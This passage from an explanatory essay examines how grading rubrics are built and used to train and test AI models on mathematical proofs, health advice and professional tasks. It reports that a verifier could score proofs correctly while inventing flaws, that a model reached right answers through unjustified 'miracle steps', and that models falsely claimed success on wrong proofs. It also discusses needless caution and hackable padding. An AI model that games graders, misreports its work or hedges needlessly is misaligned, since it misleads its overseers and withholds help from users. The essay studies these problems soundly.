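
A solution therefore loses the same half mark for a small mistake as for a missing explanation. An otherwise good solution also loses half a mark if it relies on an unproved citation.

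Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from an online archive of contests, generated proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and had mathematical experts score a sample of the proofs using the rubric. The paper doesn't identify the experts. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a judge model, which they call a verifier, to critique each proof and predict its score. If the expert gave $s$ and the verifier predicted $s'$, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, provided that it followed the required format.

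This let a verifier give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Experts therefore graded the critiques as well, and the researchers trained a second model, a meta-verifier, on those grades. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's proof scores less accurate. The researchers measured that improvement with the meta-verifier itself, so it is weaker evidence than new expert grades would be.

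Next came the prover, the model that writes proofs. Its prompt contained the rubric and asked for a solution that was "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow", followed by the prover's own critique and score. For a response in the right format, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z,$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the accuracy of the prover's own score, by the same formula as before, multiplied by the quality of its critique. If every critique gets full marks for quality, the possible rewards include:

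| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The scores reward explicitness and caution. A correct proof that skips details earns at most 0.62 out of 1. A failed attempt earns 0.24 if the prover admits the failure and nothing if it claims success. In the Open Proof Corpus, models admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs.

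For the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced the human graders with the verifier and meta-verifier. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked those that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the critiques with the lowest score, the proof received that score. A proof received a 1 only if the meta-verifier upheld none of the reported problems. DeepSeek checked these scores and found that they matched expert judgement well. Still, the procedure favours the strictest defensible reading of the rubric, since a few critiques that treat a gap as serious can outweigh many that don't mention it.

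The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. It had far more attempts than any contestant, starting from 64 proofs of each problem and refining them for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the best proofs, so a model trained on this rubric can write proofs that experts accept. But the results don't show how much the demand for detail contributed, because DeepSeek compared its prover only with other companies' models and not with the same prover under a looser rubric.

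### Right answers reached by unjustified leaps

Rubrics can also penalise bad reasoning on problems that do have a final answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on final answers alone and then studied the correct answers it had reached by faulty reasoning. Their annotators found six kinds of fault. Some were careless mistakes, such as dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero, or testing three cases and declaring a general rule. Another was the "miracle step", in which a solution states the right result after confused or disconnected work.

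The researchers suspected that the model was remembering answers. They made it answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely replies. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with the other faults. This is consistent with memorisation, though Mang and colleagues describe the link as a correlation.

For the main experiment, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem. They prompted it to target the known faults, for instance by requiring explicit links between steps, and to allow any valid method. Gemini then scored sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a small reward model to reproduce those scores. Finally, they trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems, rewarding one for correct final answers and the other according to the rubric score.

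On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The copy trained on final answers solved 26.7% of the problems, and the copy trained on rubrics solved 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and failures to check conditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer, more detailed solutions, which give a model more chances to make mistakes.

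Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and judged the results, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini rates highly. This is less worrying because the researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. They couldn't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of having a strong model as teacher.

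What counts as a miracle step also depends on the reader. The annotators used the label when they couldn't see how one line led to the next, and the researchers discarded four problems that the annotators found too hard or were unsure about. As with the leap to 1475 under OpenAI's step labels, the rubric measures what the writer has shown, which may be less than the writer knows.

### Whether mathematicians share a standard of proof

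All of these rubrics use words such as "complete" and "rigorous", but mathematicians don't all agree on what they mean. *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock, 2013) reports how 109 research mathematicians judged whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument.

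To check whether the mathematicians who accepted the argument had missed something, the researchers showed them a reason others had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds. They apparently thought the gap was acceptable, so the disagreement came from different standards rather than an oversight.

A better reply is that one argument, chosen by the researchers, is weak evidence about ordinary proofs. The best support for this reply comes from another paper by Weber, written with Czocher. *On Mathematicians' Disagreements on What Constitutes a Proof* (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but largely agreed that the typical proofs were valid. Many also knew that colleagues might disagree with them about the unusual cases.

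In the Open Proof Corpus, judges agreed nine times in ten, and most of their disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked. This is weaker support for the second study than it appears, because the judges had helped to write detailed guidelines on how many omissions a correct proof may contain, and the organisers had revised these after a pilot phase to remove ambiguities. This process settled much of the potential disagreement about standards before the main grading began. The evidence is consistent with broad agreement on typical proofs and real disagreement about gaps.

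According to Scientific American, the First Proof team, which tested AI on research problems, counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch. Journals call this "accept with minor revisions". Some answers fell close to the line, so the final scores were slightly uncertain. Under DeepSeek's rubric, a proof that needed minor revisions would get half marks.

### What machine checking settles

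A proof assistant such as Lean replaces the grader with a program. Whoever writes the proof states it and the theorem in a formal language, and the program checks that every inference follows from the rules. It uses no weights and gives no partial credit. In 2025, writing formal proofs was still much harder for models than writing proofs in prose. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a set of Putnam problems in ordinary language, while the best specialised model for formal proofs managed less than 19% on the benchmark from which those problems were taken. By late 2026, AI developers were publishing Lean versions of proofs of problems that had been open for decades.

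If Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms, whatever a pure or applied mathematician thinks of the proof's style. Lean's rule on citations resembles DeepSeek's, since a proof can rely only on results that someone has already proved in Lean, but a shared library saves authors from proving them again. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the original problem meant.

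Machine checking would not have resolved the dispute in the 2013 study. To formalise the calculus argument, someone would have to supply whatever justification was missing. Lean would then confirm the completed proof, but the mathematicians could still disagree about whether the shorter version was good enough.

Checking a proof in Lean also leaves open how much the written proof should explain, and to whom. Lean can accept a step found by automated search without showing a reader why it works. A specialist may want only the new idea in a long proof, while a student also needs the routine lemmas. Both can trust the same Lean file and still grade the accompanying paper differently for clarity.

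## Physicians' criteria for health answers

No program can check medical advice the way Lean checks a proof. OpenAI asked doctors what a good reply should contain when it built HealthBench, its 2025 test of health advice. It worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The test has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from a user, and 48,562 criteria for judging the model's replies. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail.

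### Points and consensus criteria

Physicians wrote the criteria, most of which apply to only one conversation, and gave each between −10 and 10 points. A conversation has about ten criteria on average. A judge model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks the reply against one criterion at a time. The reply's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available, so a reply that loses more points than it gains scores below zero. OpenAI averages the scores over all conversations and limits the average to between 0 and 1.

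Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, gives a simplified example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, who is afraid of needles and low blood sugar, is about to start insulin and asks what she should know.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
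| Recommends consulting a healthcare provider about the dose | 4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex technical explanation | −2 |

The sample reply meets the first four criteria and neither of the last two, so it scores 22 out of 22. If it had also invented a fact, it would score 14/22 (0.64), still more than the 12/22 (0.55) for a truthful reply that covered only the reasons for insulin and the monitoring.

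In HealthBench itself, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions.

A smaller set of 34 consensus criteria covers behaviours that physicians considered especially important. These criteria recur across conversations, but each applies to a conversation only if physicians agreed that it was relevant there. OpenAI labels this part of the test, which covers 3,671 conversations, "Validated by 2+ physicians". It is less certain that a second doctor would have written the other criteria.

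### When caution earns points

Three of HealthBench's seven themes, covering 43% of the conversations, concern caution: responding under uncertainty, seeking context and referring emergencies. For some conversations, physicians agreed on the kind of uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous wording, and asking the user a question may remove it. Irreducible uncertainty is genuine medical ambiguity, where an honest adviser must hedge no matter what the user adds. Other conversations involve no uncertainty, and hedging in them makes the advice harder to use without making it more accurate.

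Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child. This invented rubric changes its points according to whether the parent has stated the child's weight:

| Criterion | Weight missing | Weight stated |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for more information instead of giving a dose | 8 | −4 |
| Gives one specific dose | −8 | 8 |
| States the maximum number of doses per day | 4 | 4 |

A reply that states the daily maximum and asks for more information scores 1 if the parent left out the child's weight and 0 if the parent gave it. A reply that states the maximum and names a dose scores −0.33 if the weight is missing and 1 if it was given. A third reply might list doses for several weights and then ask which one applies, and doctors could reasonably disagree about whether it meets the first criterion.

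HealthBench's formula doesn't penalise needless caution by itself. An overcautious reply loses points only if a physician wrote a negative criterion for the caution, or if the caution displaces something that would have earned points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench to grade the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, counted 12,218 negative criteria among the 41,180 it applied (about 30%), but these cover every kind of fault, not just needless caution.

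OpenAI's public descriptions put more weight on too little caution than on too much. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that physicians look for "appropriately cautious" replies, which implies that a reply can be too cautious. But its list of faults includes sounding too confident, missing warning signs, and failing to ask for context or to encourage someone to seek care, and it doesn't include sending people to a doctor unnecessarily.

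HealthBench grades only one reply, which also affects how models can show caution. A doctor in a consultation would ask for the child's weight and then give the dose. A model that asks never gets to use the answer, so to earn points for both steps it has to ask for the weight and give doses for the likely weights in the same message, which makes the reply longer.

### How often physicians agree

To test agreement on the consensus criteria, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each a single reply checked against a single criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) cite OpenAI's finding that physicians agreed with each other, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians, 55% to 75% of the time. They counted disagreement among physicians in 22.5% of the cases.

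GPT-4.1, as the judge, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. Macro F1 averages this score with the F1 for "not met", so the more common verdict doesn't dominate. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

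Agreement of this kind doesn't establish that the judge is right. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, point out that 91% of the verdicts come from cases that only two clinicians graded. In the 5,105 such cases they examine about whether a reply was factually accurate, GPT-4.1 and both clinicians agreed on 3,380, or 66.2%. Assuming those shared verdicts are correct, GPT-4.1 would be 66.2% accurate and the clinicians about 88% if GPT-4.1 were wrong in all the remaining cases. If it were right in all of them, the clinicians would be 78.5% accurate. Both extremes are implausible, but the agreement figures are compatible with either, and only evidence from outside the panel could narrow the range.

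### What explains the disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why physicians disagree. They first split the variance in the verdicts between the criterion and the physician. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The physician accounted for 2.4%, so consistently strict or lenient graders explain little of the disagreement. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

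That last figure includes more than disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the quality of the reply, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad replies that both physicians recognise. Two graders of the same case disagree about 22% of the time, which for yes-or-no verdicts implies a variance within cases of 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement over the same case makes up roughly three-fifths of it.

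The researchers also modelled disagreement directly. Here the criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variance, depending on the method. Medical specialty helped very little, and so did the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. The kind of uncertainty in the conversation made a clearer difference:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
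| Irreducible only | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed more when the user had left something out, but not when the medicine was ambiguous. Disagreement was highest on criteria about seeking context (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%), and lowest on hedging (19.2%). This pattern fits the earlier example of the tenant's deposit, where two advisers with the same legal knowledge differed over whether to ask a question first. However, the uncertainty categories explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

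Some of the rest may be chance, since a physician might grade the same case differently on another day. No physician in the data graded a case twice, so nobody can separate inconsistency from settled differences of opinion. The physicians were also judging whether a reply met a criterion, and two physicians can disagree about that even if both endorse the criterion. The data are therefore little help in estimating how many physicians would reject a criterion outright.

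In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had physicians independently grade one reply to each, using criteria written for that conversation. Before discussion, the physicians' agreement had a kappa of 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers also tested five judge models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of nine set-ups. Every set-up matched the final, adjudicated verdicts better than individual physicians had matched each other, partly because adjudication had removed some of the physicians' inconsistencies from those verdicts.

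### Individual doctors or clinical guidelines

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of high-quality clinical evidence. They argue that this risks turning regional biases and doctors' idiosyncrasies into a standard, especially for low- and middle-income countries. *GAPS* (2025) adds that physicians decided how many points each criterion was worth without giving a transparent reason for ranking one above another. It instead generates criteria automatically from guidelines and ratings of the evidence.

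Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric that gave 7 points for recommending stopping a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice, apparently because nobody had reconciled different physicians' contributions. A reply that gives this advice loses a net 3 points, and one that doesn't cannot get full marks. Another rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions.

But physicians' criteria may already follow guidelines closely. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI test for clinicians' questions, and found that about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts or decisions rest directly on a guideline or similar document. Large studies of ordinary practice found that doctors' adherence to guidelines was only 55–60%. Some of that gap arises because doctors don't know the guidelines, but some may arise because doctors make sensible exceptions for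 patients and leave them out when they write criteria.

Guidelines also have weaknesses as a standard, because they can't cover every combination of conditions and professional bodies update them slowly. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman whose heart drug, diltiazem, was causing swelling. The furosemide she took for the swelling worsened her low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, which worked. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, gave an explicitly guideline-directed answer that recommended increasing the furosemide. ChatGPT for Clinicians also missed the connection.

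That single case doesn't show that individual judgement is generally better. Kaul and Khurshid would prefer to test models against real patients' outcomes. Outcomes could settle whether a treatment works, which neither a panel of doctors nor a guideline can guarantee, but not how many points a reply should lose for leaving out a reassuring explanation. GAPS's complaint about unexplained points is therefore harder to answer than the complaint about evidence, and someone still has to decide how much each item matters in a rubric generated from guidelines.

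### Criteria from another health system

Doctors in different countries work with different drugs, emergency numbers and referral rules. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) estimates that nearly 17% of HealthBench's scenarios and 60% of its criteria need changes for use in Japan or don't fit the Japanese health system at all.

Hisada and colleagues show how much those changes can affect a score. One conversation about acute chest pain was originally in Brazilian Portuguese. In the Japanese version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. This reply scored 0.51 under a machine translation of the original rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalised the reply for not mentioning aspirin. It scored 0.84 under the version that Japanese physicians had adapted. The criterion about calling an ambulance was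 worth 9 points. None of 54 replies from 18 models met the translated version of it, while 48 met the adapted version.

HealthBench's original criterion was right for a user in Brazil and became wrong only when the rubric was used for another country. OpenAI also devoted 22% of the benchmark's conversations to global health, which includes adapting advice to local resources. Adapting the rubrics raised the average score by only 0.027 and left the ranking of the models much the same.

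This defence works for ranking models but not for training them. Among the criteria whose wording changed, 17.7% of verdicts on identical replies flipped, compared with 7.3% when the judge regraded unchanged criteria. Many of these errors cancel out in an average, but in training they would directly affect the reward, as with the proof graders. For example, training with the translated chest-pain rubric would reward a model for giving a Japanese patient a Brazilian telephone number.

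### Completeness and brevity

In HealthBench, 39% of the criteria cover completeness and 8% cover communication, so a reply has many more chances to earn points by adding something than by explaining it well. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13, while replies from OpenAI's models of April 2025 averaged 0.49. The doctors are unlikely to have known so much less about medicine. They may have written badly for a chat, or left out points that other doctors thought worth listing when writing a rubric with no word limit.

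Hisada and colleagues' results also suggest that completeness affects scores more than clarity does. On their adapted rubrics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna met 84% of the communication criteria but only 43% of the completeness criteria. Weblab-MedLLM, a Japanese medical model, met 47% of the communication criteria and 63% of the completeness criteria, and scored slightly higher overall (0.510 against 0.498). A newer version of another Japanese model, LLM-jp, wrote shorter replies than the previous reasoning version, and the share of completeness criteria it met was 25 percentage points lower. Its communication results did not change significantly.

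The best answer to this objection is that missing information can hurt a patient, as when a doctor forgets to mention a dangerous side effect. HealthBench also has 360 conversations about giving the right amount of detail. And physicians seem to like the models' responses even without a list of criteria. OpenAI had a panel of physicians compare its models' responses with those of other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher on qualities including communication. This comparison only partly answers the objection, because OpenAI ran it on its own models and physicians reading at leisure may value thoroughness more than a worried patient does.

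### Successors and current scores

The scores of OpenAI's models on the original test soon rose from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The consensus criteria left less room for improvement, since GPT-4o already scored 88.7% on them and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 95.7%. Most of the difference between these models therefore comes from the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, which were also checked less.

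OpenAI released *HealthBench Professional* in April 2026. At least three physicians write and revise each rubric over three phases, which should catch contradictions like the one about stopping a medication. The benchmark has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation, which leaves fewer chances to score points by mentioning everything. About a third of the conversations come from physicians looking for weaknesses in the models.

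The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*, an online leaderboard, gives its leading model 0.7 out of 1, or roughly 70 on the scale used here. It covers only four models, so other models may have scored higher.

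Other successors have different authors or cover a narrower subject. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) is a clinician-reviewed selection of HealthBench's mental health conversations. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts on MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and left out much of what people ask about, such as everyday stress or a difficult relationship. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, has 30 yes-or-no criteria for every case.

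### Whether developers train on these rubrics

OpenAI credits its work with physicians with improving ChatGPT's responses, but doesn't say whether it trains on the rubrics made from their feedback. The physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model replies, and researchers use the rubrics to measure progress. The rubric scores might also serve as rewards in training, or researchers might only use them to find faults and choose between versions of a model. Either practice could bring ChatGPT closer to what the physicians asked for, but only the first would make their criteria a direct part of training.

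*ClinConsensus* reports training a model on physicians' verdicts, but that model grades replies and doesn't give advice. The medical experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards* trained a model that answers questions, but language models wrote the criteria. HealthBench's rising scores don't show whether training on physicians' criteria changes a model's answers, because a model that asks for context more often may have been trained on such a criterion or may have become better at noticing what is missing.

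## Contract professionals and their rules for writing criteria

AI labs also buy professional judgement through data companies and staffing agencies, which recruit lawyers, financiers, journalists and others as contractors. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the technology news site 404 Media, that thousands of contractors help improve OpenAI's models and that several lost the work because they used AI to do it.

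Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI use. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that internal rules prohibit tools including ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors. A ban on ChatGPT makes sense if the client wants a human standard, because a lawyer who has ChatGPT write her criteria gives the lab ChatGPT's standard instead of the lawyer's standard it paid for.

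Journalists do similar work. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who has worked for Meta compares AI to a car and says "humans would be the fuel behind the whole thing".

Much of the information about this market isn't public. OpenAI hasn't published the contractors' pay or project instructions. Their tasks include reviewing prompts and evaluating output, but it isn't clear how many contractors write rubrics. When they do, outsiders usually can't tell whether a criterion came from the contractor, the agency or the lab.

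### Law and finance experts at Scale AI

Scale AI, the data company that OpenAI thanked for help with its step labels, has described one such project in detail. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with 600 finance questions, 500 law questions and 19,356 criteria. Scale recruited 182 professionals to write them. The lawyers all had a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. Scale checked their CVs and tested them. The paper gives no pay rates.

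Each expert wrote questions based on real work, with 10 to 30 criteria per question. A second expert reviewed and edited them, software checked whether the criteria followed Scale's rules, and reviewers read a random sample. The experts therefore decided what a good answer contains, within Scale's rules for the form of each criterion.

Experts had to assign each criterion to one of six levels before choosing its weight. Criteria that an answer must meet to address the question get 8 to 10 points. Important but non-essential criteria get 4 to 7, and optional details get 1 to 3. The other three levels are matching penalties, down to −10 for errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical.

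Each criterion also belongs to a category. Law and finance share four categories: practical utility, handling uncertainty, supplemental insight and following instructions. Both fields also have categories for accuracy and for disclosing risks, and law adds categories for procedural correctness and for applying the law to the facts.

Only finance has a category for "process transparency and auditability". It applies the norm of explicitness by rewarding formulas, reasoning steps and references that let another professional reproduce or challenge the answer.

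The categories include two kinds of caution. "Handling uncertainty" covers stating assumptions, asking questions and setting out alternative scenarios. The legal category for risk covers disclaimers and compliance with the rules against unauthorised legal practice. A model that is certain of the law could still earn points in the risk category for holding back, because many countries reserve some legal work for licensed lawyers.

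The wording of a criterion can change the score as well. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for naming the right statute and 5 for avoiding an invalid clause. An answer that names the statute but includes the clause scores 10/15, or 0.67. If the expert instead deducts 5 points for including the clause, the same answer scores 5/10, or 0.5. Akyürek and colleagues also calculate a normalised score that removes this difference:

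$$\tilde{s} = \frac{\text{points earned} - \text{lowest possible points}}{\text{highest possible points} - \text{lowest possible points}}$$

The second wording gives (5 + 5)/(10 + 5), again 0.67. They use it to compare categories but keep the older formula for the main results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models scored lower than the best models despite writing nearly twice as much. This is some evidence that expert rubrics with many criteria don't have to reward length for its own sake.

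### What 93.9% agreement means

Scale then asked experts who hadn't written the question to mark each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed 93.9% of the time. The average rubric has 17.6 criteria, so at that rate an expert would reject about one criterion per rubric.

Agreeing with a finished criterion is much easier than writing the same one independently. Suppose two lawyers accept the same 30 points about a question, and each puts 17 of them in a rubric. Each would agree with everything in the other's rubric, but if they chose at random, they would share only about ten criteria on average (17 × 17 / 30 ≈ 9.6). Real lawyers would probably both include the most important points and so overlap more, but the 93.9% figure doesn't measure that overlap.

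The reviewers also judged criteria one at a time, and Scale didn't ask them about weights or missing points. Two lawyers could approve every criterion and still rank the same answers differently. A better test would have several experts independently write rubrics for the same question, then score the same answers with each rubric.

Experts also disagreed when they applied the criteria. Two experts checked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 questions against the rubric, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.589. This is a fair amount of disagreement for criteria that Scale required to be objective. OpenAI's o4-mini, which Scale chose as its judge model, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.603.

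### Four sets of authoring rules

Three other projects have published rules for writing criteria. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes researchers at Scale, puts its rules in a prompt to GPT-4.1. Meta gave its rules to people for *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a set of 820 reasoning problems. It barred the subject experts who wrote the problems from using language models, and each problem took about 11 person-hours from first draft to final review. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models recognise the real problem in a workplace scenario, such as a bluff in a negotiation.

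| Rules | Who drafts the criteria | How criteria count | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance experts | −10 to 10 points | Penalise undesirable content as well as rewarding good content |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 1 to 3 points | The model should fail about half the criteria |
| Patel and colleagues | Subject experts | Equally | A reader should be able to reconstruct the ideal answer from the rubric |
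| Maloo | At least three language models, with Maloo choosing among their drafts | Failing one mandatory criterion gives zero | Ask for the mechanism behind an observation |

All four sets of rules call for atomic criteria, which test one thing each, and forbid scoring the same thing twice. The first three also call for criteria to be objective and self-contained. For example, "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is self-contained because a judge can apply it without already knowing the answer, unlike "mentions the capital of Canada".

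It is less clear what counts as one thing, so someone has to decide, as with the size of a step in a proof. Patel and colleagues reject a criterion that requires an answer to name Ares as the god of war and as the son of Zeus and Hera. Their improved version splits this into two criteria, but one of them still covers both parents.

Scale's published example is a clearer breach. It concerns how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock, and one criterion gives 10 points for stating all four listed steps but none for stating only three.

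The rule that a model must fail half the criteria makes the rubric depend on the current model as well as on the question. If a model already meets 14 of 16 sound criteria, the rubric writer must find 12 more that it fails, or delete good ones. Criteria that models sometimes fail are useful for training, since a criterion that every answer meets can't distinguish between answers. But the rule is a poor guide to what a good answer contains, because a lawyer would want to keep "gives the correct filing deadline" however often models got it right.

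According to the same prompt, the number of criteria "varies by accounts and task types". This sounds like guidance originally written for contractors serving several clients, though the paper doesn't give its origin.

Patel and colleagues let judge models influence the criteria too, by testing draft rubrics on several of them and rewriting criteria that repeatedly produced uncertain judgments. These rewrites should make scores more stable, but they may also remove points that an expert can recognise and a language model can't.

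Their rules also require criteria to rest on official sources, not opinions. This should prevent most disputes, but at least one rubric still depends on a judgement about how much a single anachronism should count against a document. The problem includes a letter dated 1955 that contains a ZIP code, a type of American postal code introduced in 1963. The rubric requires the answer to say that the letter is probably inauthentic and that a historian can't rely on it as evidence that the meeting it describes took place. A historian might accept the point about the ZIP code and still suspect that someone had retyped a genuine letter on later stationery.

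### Explanations and mandatory criteria

Maloo's rules go furthest beyond checking whether facts are present. In a task about announcing layoffs, an answer meets the weak criterion if it identifies the remaining employees as the audience, which a model could do by restating the task. The improved criterion also requires the answer to explain that these employees matter most because they determine the company's future and might leave.

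Maloo treats a claim and its explanation as one insight, an explicit exception to the rule on atomic criteria. If the criterion were split, an answer could mention the audience in one paragraph and the risk of resignations in another, and earn both points without connecting them. But only 15% of KWBench's 1,131 mandatory criteria require a mechanism.

Each task has five mandatory criteria, five good-to-have criteria and five ideal ones. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is

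$$0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i,$$

where $g$ and $i$ are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that it meets. An answer that misses only one mandatory criterion would score 14/15, or 0.93, if all criteria counted equally. Here it scores zero. Maloo's argument is that good writing can't make up for certain errors, such as a contract review that misses the liability clause. Olympiad graders have a similar reason for giving little credit to half a proof.

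The rule also means that one mistaken or disputed criterion can give a good answer a score of zero. In one task, a job candidate says that a rival has offered her $210,000, and the employer can pay at most $195,000. To pass, an answer must advise against offering the maximum straight away, identify signs of a bluff and show willingness to lose her. Another experienced manager might offer $195,000 at once, because losing the candidate would cost more than the saving, but an answer that recommended this would fail.

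Practitioners checked that KWBench's scenarios were realistic and that the documented reasoning resembled an expert's. But Maloo has no human baseline, so it is unknown how many experienced managers would pass. He also acknowledges that the tasks reflect Western professional norms.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Snorkel AI, another data company, present a taxonomy of rubric flaws called RIFT. They developed it from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The last column of the table below compares RIFT with the four sets of authoring rules.

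| Failure | What goes wrong | Closest authoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words such as "clear" have no examples or thresholds | Objective criteria |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader has no answer, source or procedure to check against | Self-contained criteria |
| Non-atomic criteria | One item bundles several requirements | Atomic criteria |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires | Cover the whole ideal answer |
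| Rigid criteria | The rubric is stricter than the task | Maloo's check for a single "right answer" |
| Redundant criteria | The same behaviour counts twice | No overlap |
| Hackability | Padding can earn top marks | Maloo's demand for mechanisms |
| Misalignment | The rubric grades the wrong objective | Expert review of accuracy and relevance |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Secondary items make up for a core failure | Scale's six levels, Maloo's mandatory criteria |

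The first three failures make a rubric unreliable, so that graders reach different verdicts. The other six concern validity, or whether the rubric measures what it should. The rules that most of the projects share mainly protect reliability. They do less to prevent a rubric that graders apply consistently but that rewards the wrong thing.

Aich and colleagues tested the taxonomy by introducing known faults into 60 human-written rubrics. A simple classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric identified the fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubric. The comparison favours the classifier because it used the change from the original, while Claude saw only one version. Somebody checking a new rubric would have no original to compare it with. Claude also recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound, so it would be unreliable for checking rubrics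 on its own.

They then looked for miscalibrated weights in the original rubrics. Five simulated experts voted on whether each criterion was essential, and the researchers turned the votes into a content validity ratio:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts and $n_e$ is the number who voted "essential". Four votes out of five give 0.6, and two give −0.2. In the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, heavier criteria were only slightly more likely to be voted essential, with an average rank correlation of 0.195. The correlation was negative in ten rubrics, which Aich and colleagues describe as weighting the criteria backwards.

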